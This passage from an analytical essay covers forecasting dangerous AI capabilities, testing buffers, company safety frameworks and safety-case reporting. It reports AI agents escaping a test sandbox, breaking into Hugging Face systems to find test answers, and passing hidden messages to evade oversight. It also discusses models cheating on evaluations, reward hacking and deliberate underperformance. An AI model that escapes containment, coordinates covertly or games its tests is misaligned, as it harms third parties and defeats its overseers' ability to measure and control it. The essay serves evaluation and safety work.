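The middle column covers the time between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and all three of its values lie inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours). The measurement was therefore compatible with growth rates that lead to end-of-year values differing by a factor of 16. More measurements would distinguish these rates, but by then much of the year would be over, and a testing schedule designed for the slow rate would already have left gaps between tests that were too long.

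Cotra's experience was common. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress, although company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

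A gap of 62 percentage points may exaggerate the error in timing, since scores can move quickly through the middle of a benchmark's range. But the error still matters to anyone relying on the forecast. A developer who had planned to add safeguards when scores passed 50% would not have expected to need them until 2027.

When most forecasters miss in the same direction, they probably share an assumption, such as that the recent pace will continue. Averaging their guesses would help if their errors were independent, because some would guess too high and others too low. With a shared assumption, agreement among ten forecasters is much weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts. An evaluator can ask each forecaster what growth rate they assumed, then calculate when the ability would arrive if growth were twice as fast.

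### Training runs that turn out differently

Even a correct forecast of the average training run can be wrong about the next one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments in which models were trained on tasks such as addition and tested on longer problems than they had trained on. At many model sizes, runs that differed only in their random seed fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer problems and one that did poorly. As model size increased, performance on the same task improved smoothly for some seeds and suddenly for others.

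Suppose the share of training runs that acquire an ability rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five model sizes. The average score then rises in equal steps. But a developer normally trains only one model of each size, and the first three may lack the ability while the fourth performs almost perfectly. Where the jump falls depends partly on chance, so even a developer who could predict the average exactly could not predict which model would be the first to have the ability.

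A low score may still be accurate about the present model, because that is the model the evaluator tested. It is weaker evidence about a second training run with the same recipe. If five runs with different seeds all produce models without the ability, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that would produce it is 45%.

Ordinary language-model training seems steadier than this. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Benchmark performance, internal representations and the course of training were stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

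These findings are compatible. A model trained on general text learns thousands of things at once, so luck in learning one of them hardly changes its overall behaviour. A narrow ability that some runs acquire and others don't could vary much more between seeds. Ten seeds would also miss many rare outliers, because an ability that appears in 5% of runs will be absent from all ten about 60% of the time. It seems reasonable to treat the seed as a minor source of error for broad abilities, and as a larger one for a narrow ability that similar models have only just begun to show.

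The settings of a training run, such as its learning rate, also cause variation, especially in the small models that forecasters rely on. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters from models with 4 to 34 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they found no regular trend. The trend was still unreliable with 16 combinations, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

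This is partly good news, because some trends that look irregular may reflect poorly tuned small models, which more tuning can fix. But Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that small errors still compound when someone extrapolates the loss. Their experiments also concern the loss, and forecasts of ability are even less certain because the link between loss and ability is itself uncertain.

### How far ahead forecasts can reach

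Some abilities are nevertheless predictable. Howe's monitor forecast when induction would appear, and PassUntil predicted a coding score from smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case, in which every available model still scores about as well as guessing.

They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data moves the point further. They described the score of a model with pre-training loss L as

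score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how fast the score then rises. Fine-tuning on D examples changes E, and they modelled the change as

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

with k, α and C fitted to the results. To forecast when a model will have the ability without fine-tuning, they extended this curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

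They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks they tried, the predicted E was within 0.1 nats of the true value. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked.

| Benchmark | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the strongest model needed for the forecast |
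|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

This result counters the claim that nobody can predict an ability from models that lack it, but the forecast's range is short. If a developer's next model uses ten times as much compute, a forecast that reaches four times ahead covers about 60% of the distance on a logarithmic scale. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's prediction of performance 1,000 times ahead, which concerned abilities that smaller models already showed.

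The tolerance of 0.1 nats may also be less strict than it sounds. In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a difficult coding benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter version scored only 0.16%. They predicted that this would happen 0.15 nats beyond that model, at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats would mean a large error in model size. They could not check the forecast because it concerned models larger than any in the series.

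The method needs a task that someone has already identified, examples to train on, and a future model built much like the present ones. Snell and colleagues add that it may work less well for agents that must combine many skills. The method is still useful when the forecast is too uncertain to rely on. If a model scores at chance when prompted but clearly above chance after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, that difference is itself an early sign, and an evaluator can set a monitor to flag it.

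Wu and Lo propose a forecasting method that needs no fine-tuning. It fits separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the point where the overall score takes off, and averages the two. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, it predicted the rise better than the usual S-shaped curve did. But they located the take-off by eye from the full results and chose the shapes of the curves after seeing how easy and hard questions behaved, neither of which a forecaster could do before the take-off.

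Some of the progress since then has been in predicting things other than abilities. In a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues still use the fourfold result to illustrate how to forecast an ability. They also describe work from 2026 that predicts reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards while its answers get worse for users. Signals logged during training predicted it with an AUROC of 0.82, which is well above guessing but far from certain. Reward hacking is a training failure, not an ability, so this result is weak evidence about how well dangerous skills can be forecast.

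A developer can test its forecasting method by using its older models to predict the scores of its newest ones. The forecaster chooses the measure, the scale and the rule for extrapolating before seeing the newest models' scores. Repeating this for many abilities shows how often the method fails, including how often it predicts that an ability will appear later than it did. Snell and colleagues succeeded in four cases out of four at their shortest range, but that record is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. The test should include abilities that the forecaster found hard to predict as well as easy ones. It should also cover as large an increase in compute as the next model will bring, because success over a twofold increase doesn't show that the method works over a tenfold one.

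## Gaps between tests and abilities nobody tested for

If a developer tests for a dangerous ability in January, gets no warning and schedules the next test for July, it is predicting that nothing it trains in between will become dangerous.

Developers use a buffer to make that assumption safer. Suppose a time horizon of 40 hours is dangerous and the developer sets the alarm at 20 hours. A model that scores just under 20 in January will still be below 40 in July if time horizons take more than six months to double. A lack of warnings justifies further training only until the model's time horizon could have reached 40 hours.

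### What three developers' frameworks allow

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies, most of which define dangerous capability levels for companies to check test results against. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they handle the time between tests.

Google DeepMind has the most explicit buffer. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model has reached none of the framework's levels, the company considers the risk acceptable for further development and deployment. It may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. But its rules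 for assessing risk don't specify the buffer's size or a maximum interval between tests, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is large enough for that interval.

These provisions have changed little since Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* of February 2025. In September 2025 the company sharpened its definitions of the critical levels and described in more detail how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels", which cover significant risks that may appear below the critical levels (Google DeepMind, 2025, update to the September announcement).

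The timing of full assessments depends mainly on releases. Google DeepMind runs one before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or large gains that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, it considers factors such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and it may run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. If a narrow ability improves without changing the general scores, Google DeepMind might not run the full assessment. For example, if this screening misses 20% of dangerous changes and the full assessment misses 10% of the rest, the two together miss 28%.

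A model can also set off an alert and turn out to be far from the critical level. Google DeepMind may then change the threshold, which is reasonable if the alert was too sensitive.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) allowed it to deploy a model with existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4 (2026), Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following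 alone.

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which consider capabilities, threats and safeguards together and assess whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A test that raises no warning is therefore one piece of evidence in a larger assessment, which seems better than treating it as automatic permission to continue. But if no one set the test and its threshold beforehand, it is harder for outsiders to notice when someone explains away a warning.

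The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. High is therefore partly an early warning of Critical. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company planned to combine cheap, scalable tests with rigorous but less frequent "Deep Dives". In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but that August the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework.

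### Caught in time, caught too late, or no warning at all

Barnett and Thiergart describe three ways in which a schedule of this kind can turn out. With an alarm at 20 hours and danger at 40, they look like this:

- **The warning comes in time.** A test finds a model at 25 hours, and the developer adds safeguards before any model reaches 40.
- **The gap is shorter than the testing interval.** A model scores 18 hours at one test, and its successor passes 40 before the next. Both results are accurate, but the warning comes too late.
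- **The warning sign and the dangerous ability arrive together.** A new training method might improve both at once, so no model ever has one without the other.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers have little support for assuming the first outcome. How likely the second is depends on how fast the ability grows. If it doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

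The time horizon is the best-documented example. METR (2026) reports that in its original data, released in March 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The table's assumptions are smooth growth, a twofold buffer and a test every six months.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Time to cross the buffer | Chance that no test falls inside the buffer |
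|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 7 months | 0% |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 4 months | 33% |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 3.6 months | 40% |

At the old rate, a test always took place while the ability was between the alarm level and the dangerous level. At the new rate, the ability passes through this buffer between tests 40% of the time, and the alarm then sounds as much as 2.4 months after the ability becomes dangerous. This could happen even if the developer followed its testing schedule and never changed the buffer.

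Safeguards also take time to put in place. If that takes r months, the buffer has to be at least

2^((t + r)/d)

For a developer that tests every six months and takes one month to respond, a twofold buffer was just enough when the doubling time was seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the developer needs a buffer of about 3.9 times. Testing every two months would reduce that to 1.8 times.

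The raw score can show whether a result is reassuring enough. At the new growth rate, if a model scores 12 hours today, its successor in six months would score about 38, just below the dangerous level. If a model scores 15 today, its successor would score about 48, above that level. Both current scores are below the alarm threshold of 20, but only the score of 12 justifies waiting six months, and only if the growth rate is accurate.

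More frequent testing does not help when the warning sign and the danger arrive together. Suppose this happens for 10% of dangerous abilities, and the other 90% grow at the new rate. Testing every six months gives no timely warning for 46% of all dangerous abilities. Testing every three months lowers this to 10%, and shorter intervals cannot lower it further. If the prior probability is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the lack of a warning would lower the probability to 10.8% with six-monthly tests and 2.6% with three-monthly ones.

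### How firm the doubling time is

A twofold buffer with tests every six months becomes unreliable if the doubling time is less than six months. The estimated doubling time is 3.6 months, which would have to be 40% too short for the buffer to hold. ErnestScribbler's checks changed an earlier estimate by less than 10%, and a similar error here would put the doubling time between about 3.2 and 4 months.

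Other choices matter more. METR reported in January 2026 that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and that it had timed people on only about one in six of its longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Two months later, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less, which made growth look slower. The four-month doubling time that Newsroom America attributes to the original plot also matches METR's later data better than its first release.

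The larger uncertainty is about the future. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to METR's January data. The models matched past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. A developer choosing a testing interval should therefore not rely on the best-fitting curve alone. If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, growth would be tenfold in six months.

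Some evidence suggests that AI itself is speeding up progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The finding is hard to check because METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

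Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for this kind of change. One way to meet it is for AI progress to become twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, with automated research as a plausible cause. METR's central estimate is close to a doubling, although METR used a different baseline. It is useful to monitor the growth rate as well as the level of capability, because faster growth can make a buffer inadequate while every model is still below the alarm.

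Measurement error also uses up part of the buffer. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's revised interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, which is more than a twofold buffer would cover.

Task length is also only an indirect measure of danger, and METR measures it mostly on software tasks. In METR's November update, models were weaker at work that requires judgement and worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model's time horizon could double without the model getting any better at helping someone produce a biological weapon, which depends partly on laboratory work. A narrow hacking skill could improve much faster than the time horizon.

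The 50% success rate may also be the wrong one to use. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept succeeding one time in five. METR (2026) warns that its 20% and 80% time horizons are not fully independent of the 50% figure, because it uses one simple curve for all three. It is better to calculate the growth rate from repeated tests of the dangerous ability itself, and to use task length only where no such series of tests exists.

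### Gains made after the test

A model can become more dangerous after its last test without any further training. Project Naptime's scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fourteenfold, more than a twofold buffer would have covered.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap between a warning sign and a dangerous ability depends on more than computing power. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same compute, and new techniques can improve a finished model. Even a modest advance in elicitation might make the warning sign and the dangerous ability appear at the same time. Some frameworks try to account for this by measuring progress in "effective compute", which includes better algorithms as well as more computation. But a developer can't estimate the effect of a new technique before someone invents it.

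Google DeepMind tries to anticipate some of these gains by testing models with the scaffolds and computation that people are likely to use. The buffer has to cover the gains that this testing doesn't anticipate. If a new tool could double a model's time horizon and six months of training could multiply it by 3.2, the buffer needs to be more than sixfold.

The date of the next test should therefore also depend on events outside the training run. A developer could retest its deployed models when a much better scaffold appears, or when users report a success that the original testers did not achieve. OpenAI's framework, in a passage that AI Lab Watch quotes, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, which is a good reason to repeat the test even if the weights have not changed.

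### Abilities that are not on the list

A framework can set buffers only for abilities that someone has thought of. Google DeepMind's framework covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research together with misalignment. The company continues to look for others. OpenAI's framework has three main categories, plus "Research Categories" such as long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards.

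Barnett and Thiergart doubt that people can list every danger, because models learn from different data than humans do, and in different ways. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that specialists miss. Models might also learn to acquire new abilities by themselves, which would soon make a fixed list of tests outdated. And if AI systems do most of the research, people may no longer understand it well enough to know what to test for.

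An evaluator can roughly estimate how incomplete a list of dangerous abilities is by asking two teams to draw up lists separately. Suppose one team names 20 abilities, the other names 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all dangerous abilities, the total is about 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are missing. If only six abilities appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 50, with 21 missing.

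This estimate is probably too low, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things. It is most useful as a warning when there is little overlap between the teams' findings, which is a clear sign that the list is incomplete. A large overlap doesn't show that the list is complete, because the teams may just think alike.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to their test tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on Sol also took part.

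OpenAI had evaluated Sol's hacking ability beforehand. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) includes results from two outside evaluators, UK AISI and the security company Irregular.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, expert-level hacking challenges | 85% | 95% |
| UK AISI, simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
| Irregular, flaws in current software and hardware | 11 of 205 challenges | 19 of 197 challenges |

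UK AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if someone had already given it access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* was more reassuring about the change from GPT-5.5, which had also found the most severe flaws. OpenAI rated Sol High but not Critical, and wrote that in testing Sol and a smaller model were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The agents had reached the internet the day before the card's date, but OpenAI did not discover this until later in the month.

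In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". This does not prove that Sol's rating was wrong, since a different model did most of the damage. The public record does not show whether any earlier evaluation had indicated that the research model could do this. OpenAI was measuring that model's hacking ability when the incident happened.

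The agents also had an advantage that a test of separate agents would not measure. They were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to share their discoveries by leaving messages for one another. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of completing each one. An agent working alone succeeds one time in a million, and even 500 separate agents have only a 0.05% chance that any succeeds. If the 500 share each solution and then all attempt the next step, the group has a 98% chance of completing the attack. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes independent attempts, but the example shows how accurate tests of single agents could give almost no warning about what a group can do.

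The evaluations had therefore shown that one of the two models was strong at hacking, but had given no warning of an attack of this kind. Hacking ability is separate from a tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure during a test, and OpenAI created an evaluation for that tendency on these tasks only after the incident. The system card did report that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Fortune (2026) adds that in April Anthropic had disclosed that an early version of Mythos broke out of an isolated environment when told to. Developers thus had evidence that a model could escape, although OpenAI's agents acted without such an instruction.

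Other monitoring had picked up signs of trouble. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity linked to the same hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. When it later reviewed a training run behind the research model, it found that serious unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. That review used monitors that OpenAI had improved after learning what to look for, so it does not show that the earlier monitors would have detected the trend.

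The incident also exposed a weakness in using High as a warning of Critical. OpenAI had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since GPT-5.3-Codex, so the rating no longer showed how close the next model would be to Critical. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's hacking challenges for the High level, which left almost no room to measure further progress. In the test for Critical, it produced no complete exploit. Several tests in between gave graded results, but OpenAI had not set thresholds for them. On 7 August, 29 days after the date on Sol's system card, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

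Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating mainly restricted deployment, and the company never intended to release the research model. It was testing the model with reduced safeguards to measure its full ability. After the incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also began to require monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. A developer that waits for a test result before adding such safeguards assumes that the test itself is safe to run. If a model might be able to escape, the developer needs to have the safeguards for the dangerous level in place before the test begins.

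## What an evaluator may report and decide when nothing fired

When monitors raise no warning, someone will use the evaluator's description of that result to decide whether to release the model. "The model produced no working exploit in 1,000 attempts" only describes what happened. "Amateurs are unlikely to get a working exploit out of this model before March" also needs evidence about the amateurs, the testers' effort and the pace of progress. "The model can't write exploits" would need evidence, which evaluators almost never have, that the test would have detected the ability in any form.

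### The inability argument, premise by premise

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers keep a safety case up to date until the system goes out of service.

Clymer and colleagues explain the kinds of safety case for AI with a story about a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). An evaluator who relies on silent capability monitors is making an inability argument, which holds that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. It has six premises:

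| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The testers have listed ways that users or the model could cause the harm | They thought only of familiar attacks |
| A model that could carry out these strategies could also do the proxy tasks | The model has a route that doesn't need the tested skill |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | Someone ran or marked the tests wrongly |
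| Fine-tuning would have brought the ability out | The examples were too few, or showed a method that doesn't suit the model |
| The model will keep failing the tasks for as long as it is in use | It learns from its users, or someone modifies it |
| The testers are about as good as the users and the model at finding dangerous strategies | Users build a better scaffold |

A silent monitor supports only the third premise. The others need evidence of their own.

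Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model fails even those, small errors in the other premises matter less. Their example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

They rate the inability argument as practical and potentially strong, but expect it to stop working as models improve, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. This has already begun for hacking. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, so it can argue only that the model lacks Critical-level ability.

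### Filling in the argument for hacking

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work the argument out for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into smaller claims until a test result can support one directly. One branch runs as follows:

1. The danger is that the model lets a technical non-expert find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
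2. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them.
3. Experiments with people show how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model, which sets the threshold.
4. The model attempts the tasks, and its score stays below the threshold.

Goemans and colleagues list *defeaters*, which are reasons why each step might fail. Evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks the model does badly on. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of dangers may be incomplete. A hostile state may also have a private collection of software flaws, which would give it better training data than the evaluators have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds conservatively to allow for such advantages.

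One proposal is to test the least sophisticated dangerous scenarios, on the grounds that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This works if models gain abilities in roughly the order that people find them difficult. It is weaker for models that fail some easy tasks and pass harder ones.

Tests under the template can't cover new kinds of attack, so it relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. These measures may fail because damage could come faster than anyone notices it, companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. This part of the case shows only that the developer is ready to react, so an evaluator shouldn't describe it as evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

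The template also gives no evidence for some of its assumptions, including that ordinary under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a similar sketch and warns that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound, even for near-term systems.

### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, these largely match Clymer and colleagues' premises about threats, proxy tasks and elicitation. Claims about future models need more assumptions, including these:

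- The warning sign is a necessary step towards the dangerous ability.
- Somebody is tracking everything that makes models better, including data, architecture and training methods as well as compute.
- Forecasts based on the tests are accurate enough to rely on.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could feasibly track what goes into their models. They don't think anyone can yet rigorously justify the claim that a warning sign must come first, and they say forecasters have no track record. They want development to stop if experts find a justification inadequate.

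There is little reason not to publish the assumptions, provided the list doesn't help attackers. The stopping rule is more contentious. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want every assumption to hold with very high probability, but they also say that nobody knows how to justify some of these assumptions for models that act on their own. Applied literally, the rule would stop work on any high-risk system of this kind.

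An evaluator could instead attach a probability to each assumption, as in the earlier estimate of how likely a test is to be blind, and accept the remaining risk if the harm is moderate. An evaluator can defend such a figure for an ability with good positive controls, but for a threat that nobody has seen before it may be little more than a guess, and then Barnett and Thiergart's caution is more persuasive.

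### Adding a monitor with different weaknesses

Using a different kind of monitor can strengthen a claim much more than repeating the same test. In the earlier example, no number of silent runs could bring the probability below 11.1%, because the monitor had an even chance of being blind. Suppose that monitor is a set of hacking tasks. The evaluator adds a measurement inside the network with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its weaknesses are unrelated to those of the tasks. If it also stays silent, the odds become

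0.125 × 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.039

which is a probability of 3.8%. The network measurement misses nearly a third of cases, but it can catch the ability when the hacking tasks are blind to it. Even one silent run of each monitor would leave only 4.2%.

The gain is smaller if the monitors share weaknesses. In every row below, the network measurement has an average miss rate of 30%:

| Its miss rate when the hacking tasks are blind | Its miss rate when the hacking tasks work | Probability of the ability after silence |
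|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 3.8% |
| 45% | 15% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 0% | 7.3% |

If many runs of the hacking tasks raise no warning and the model still has the ability, those tasks almost certainly cannot detect it. Only the left-hand column then affects the result.

This matters for choosing positive controls. If the evaluator measured the 30% only on abilities that the hacking tasks also catch, the true figure in the left-hand column could be much higher. If it were 95%, the network measurement would add no information and the probability would stay at 11.1%. A developer can check this by training a model to fail the hacking tasks on purpose and seeing whether the network measurement still detects the ability.

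### How low the probability has to be

Whether 3.8% is low enough depends on what could happen if the model has the ability. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment as an example of an acceptable limit. If there is a 3.8% chance that the model has the ability, the deployment meets that limit only if the ability would lead to a catastrophe less than 2.6% of the time. If the chance is 11.1%, the ability would have to lead to a catastrophe less than 0.9% of the time.

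They also recommend tolerating lower probabilities for graver harms, as aviation regulators do. Comparing the benefit of release with the expected damage supports the same rule. Suppose releasing the model now is worth B, and would cause expected damage of H if the model has the ability. Release is then worthwhile only when the probability that it has the ability is below B/H. If B is $10 million, the limit is 10% for damage of $100 million, 1% for $1 billion and 0.01% for $100 billion. A probability of 3.8% is acceptable only in the first case.

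The developer shouldn't choose the limit alone, because it receives much of the benefit while other people may suffer most of the damage. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the safety case has already set the limit. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says the evidence required should also depend on who would bear the consequences of errors, whether the damage is reversible and what alternatives are feasible.

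Instead of a full release, the developer can usually limit access or add safeguards that reduce the expected damage. If the risk is acceptable only because of the safeguards, the evaluator should say so in the report. Otherwise, a reader might think the risk is acceptable because the monitor raised no warning, and later agree to remove the safeguards.

### Two reports of the same silent result

The two invented reports below describe the same tests:

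| | Weak report | Strong report |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "Dangerous cyber capabilities" | Writing working exploits for unknown browser flaws without human help |
| Version tested | "The model" | Final checkpoint, in a helpful-only version |
| Elicitation | "Extensive testing" | 60 person-days by two teams, using fine-tuning and a scaffold, with no gain in partial credit over the last 30 |
| Result | "Below our threshold" | No exploits in 4,000 attempts, and at best two of five stages completed. The alarm level, set beforehand, was one exploit |
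| Error rates | Not given | Missed 2 of 20 models trained to have the ability and fired on 1 of 20 without it |
| Period covered | Not given | Four months |
| Events that void the result | Not given | Further training, a much better scaffold, theft of the weights, or evidence that the model recognised the test |

Unlike the weak report, the strong report lets readers calculate how much the lack of a warning should lower the probability they assign to the model having the ability. If every miss rate was equally plausible beforehand, two misses in 20 give an average miss rate of 13.6%, with a 95% upper bound of 28%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the lack of a warning then lowers a prior probability of 20% to 3.5%. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the procedure can't detect a naturally arising ability would get 5.4% instead.

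The report needs an end date even if nobody changes the weights, because scaffolds improve. The date matters more if the claim also covers the developer's next model, because time horizons more than double in four months at the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to revoke approval if it doesn't. Auditors can do this much more easily when the report lists the events that would void it.

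### METR's wording, from GPT-5 to Mythos 5.1

METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5 had several features of the strong report. *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR left some details and specific wording of the checklist out of the public version. Sato, who answered readers' questions about the report, said the omissions did not affect the conclusions.

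In November 2025 METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had not trained the model directly to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements and said its assessment assumed they were true, so a reader knows which parts of the conclusion depend on OpenAI's word.

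METR also limited its claim to two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and AI that can sustain itself outside human control. It found that further development would pose a low risk of either over the next six months if trends held, but said it couldn't rule out a break in the trend. In its worst-case projection, OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR considered even 20 hours too short to pose either danger.

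The report gave detection rates for METR's own checks. The monitor for cheating caught 95% of known examples, and the one for deliberate underperformance caught 79% of artificial ones. On 51 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the second monitor raised seven alarms, and METR's staff judged all of them false. The 79% rate is useful, but it may not hold for a model that is really hiding an ability, because such a model might reason less openly than in the artificial examples.

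By February 2026, METR's central estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, already close to the worst case for April. The projection covered a different company's models, so this estimate doesn't refute it. But because METR had published a number and a date, readers could see how quickly the margin was shrinking.

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol went less well, because Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR (2026) reports three estimates of its time horizon:

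| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

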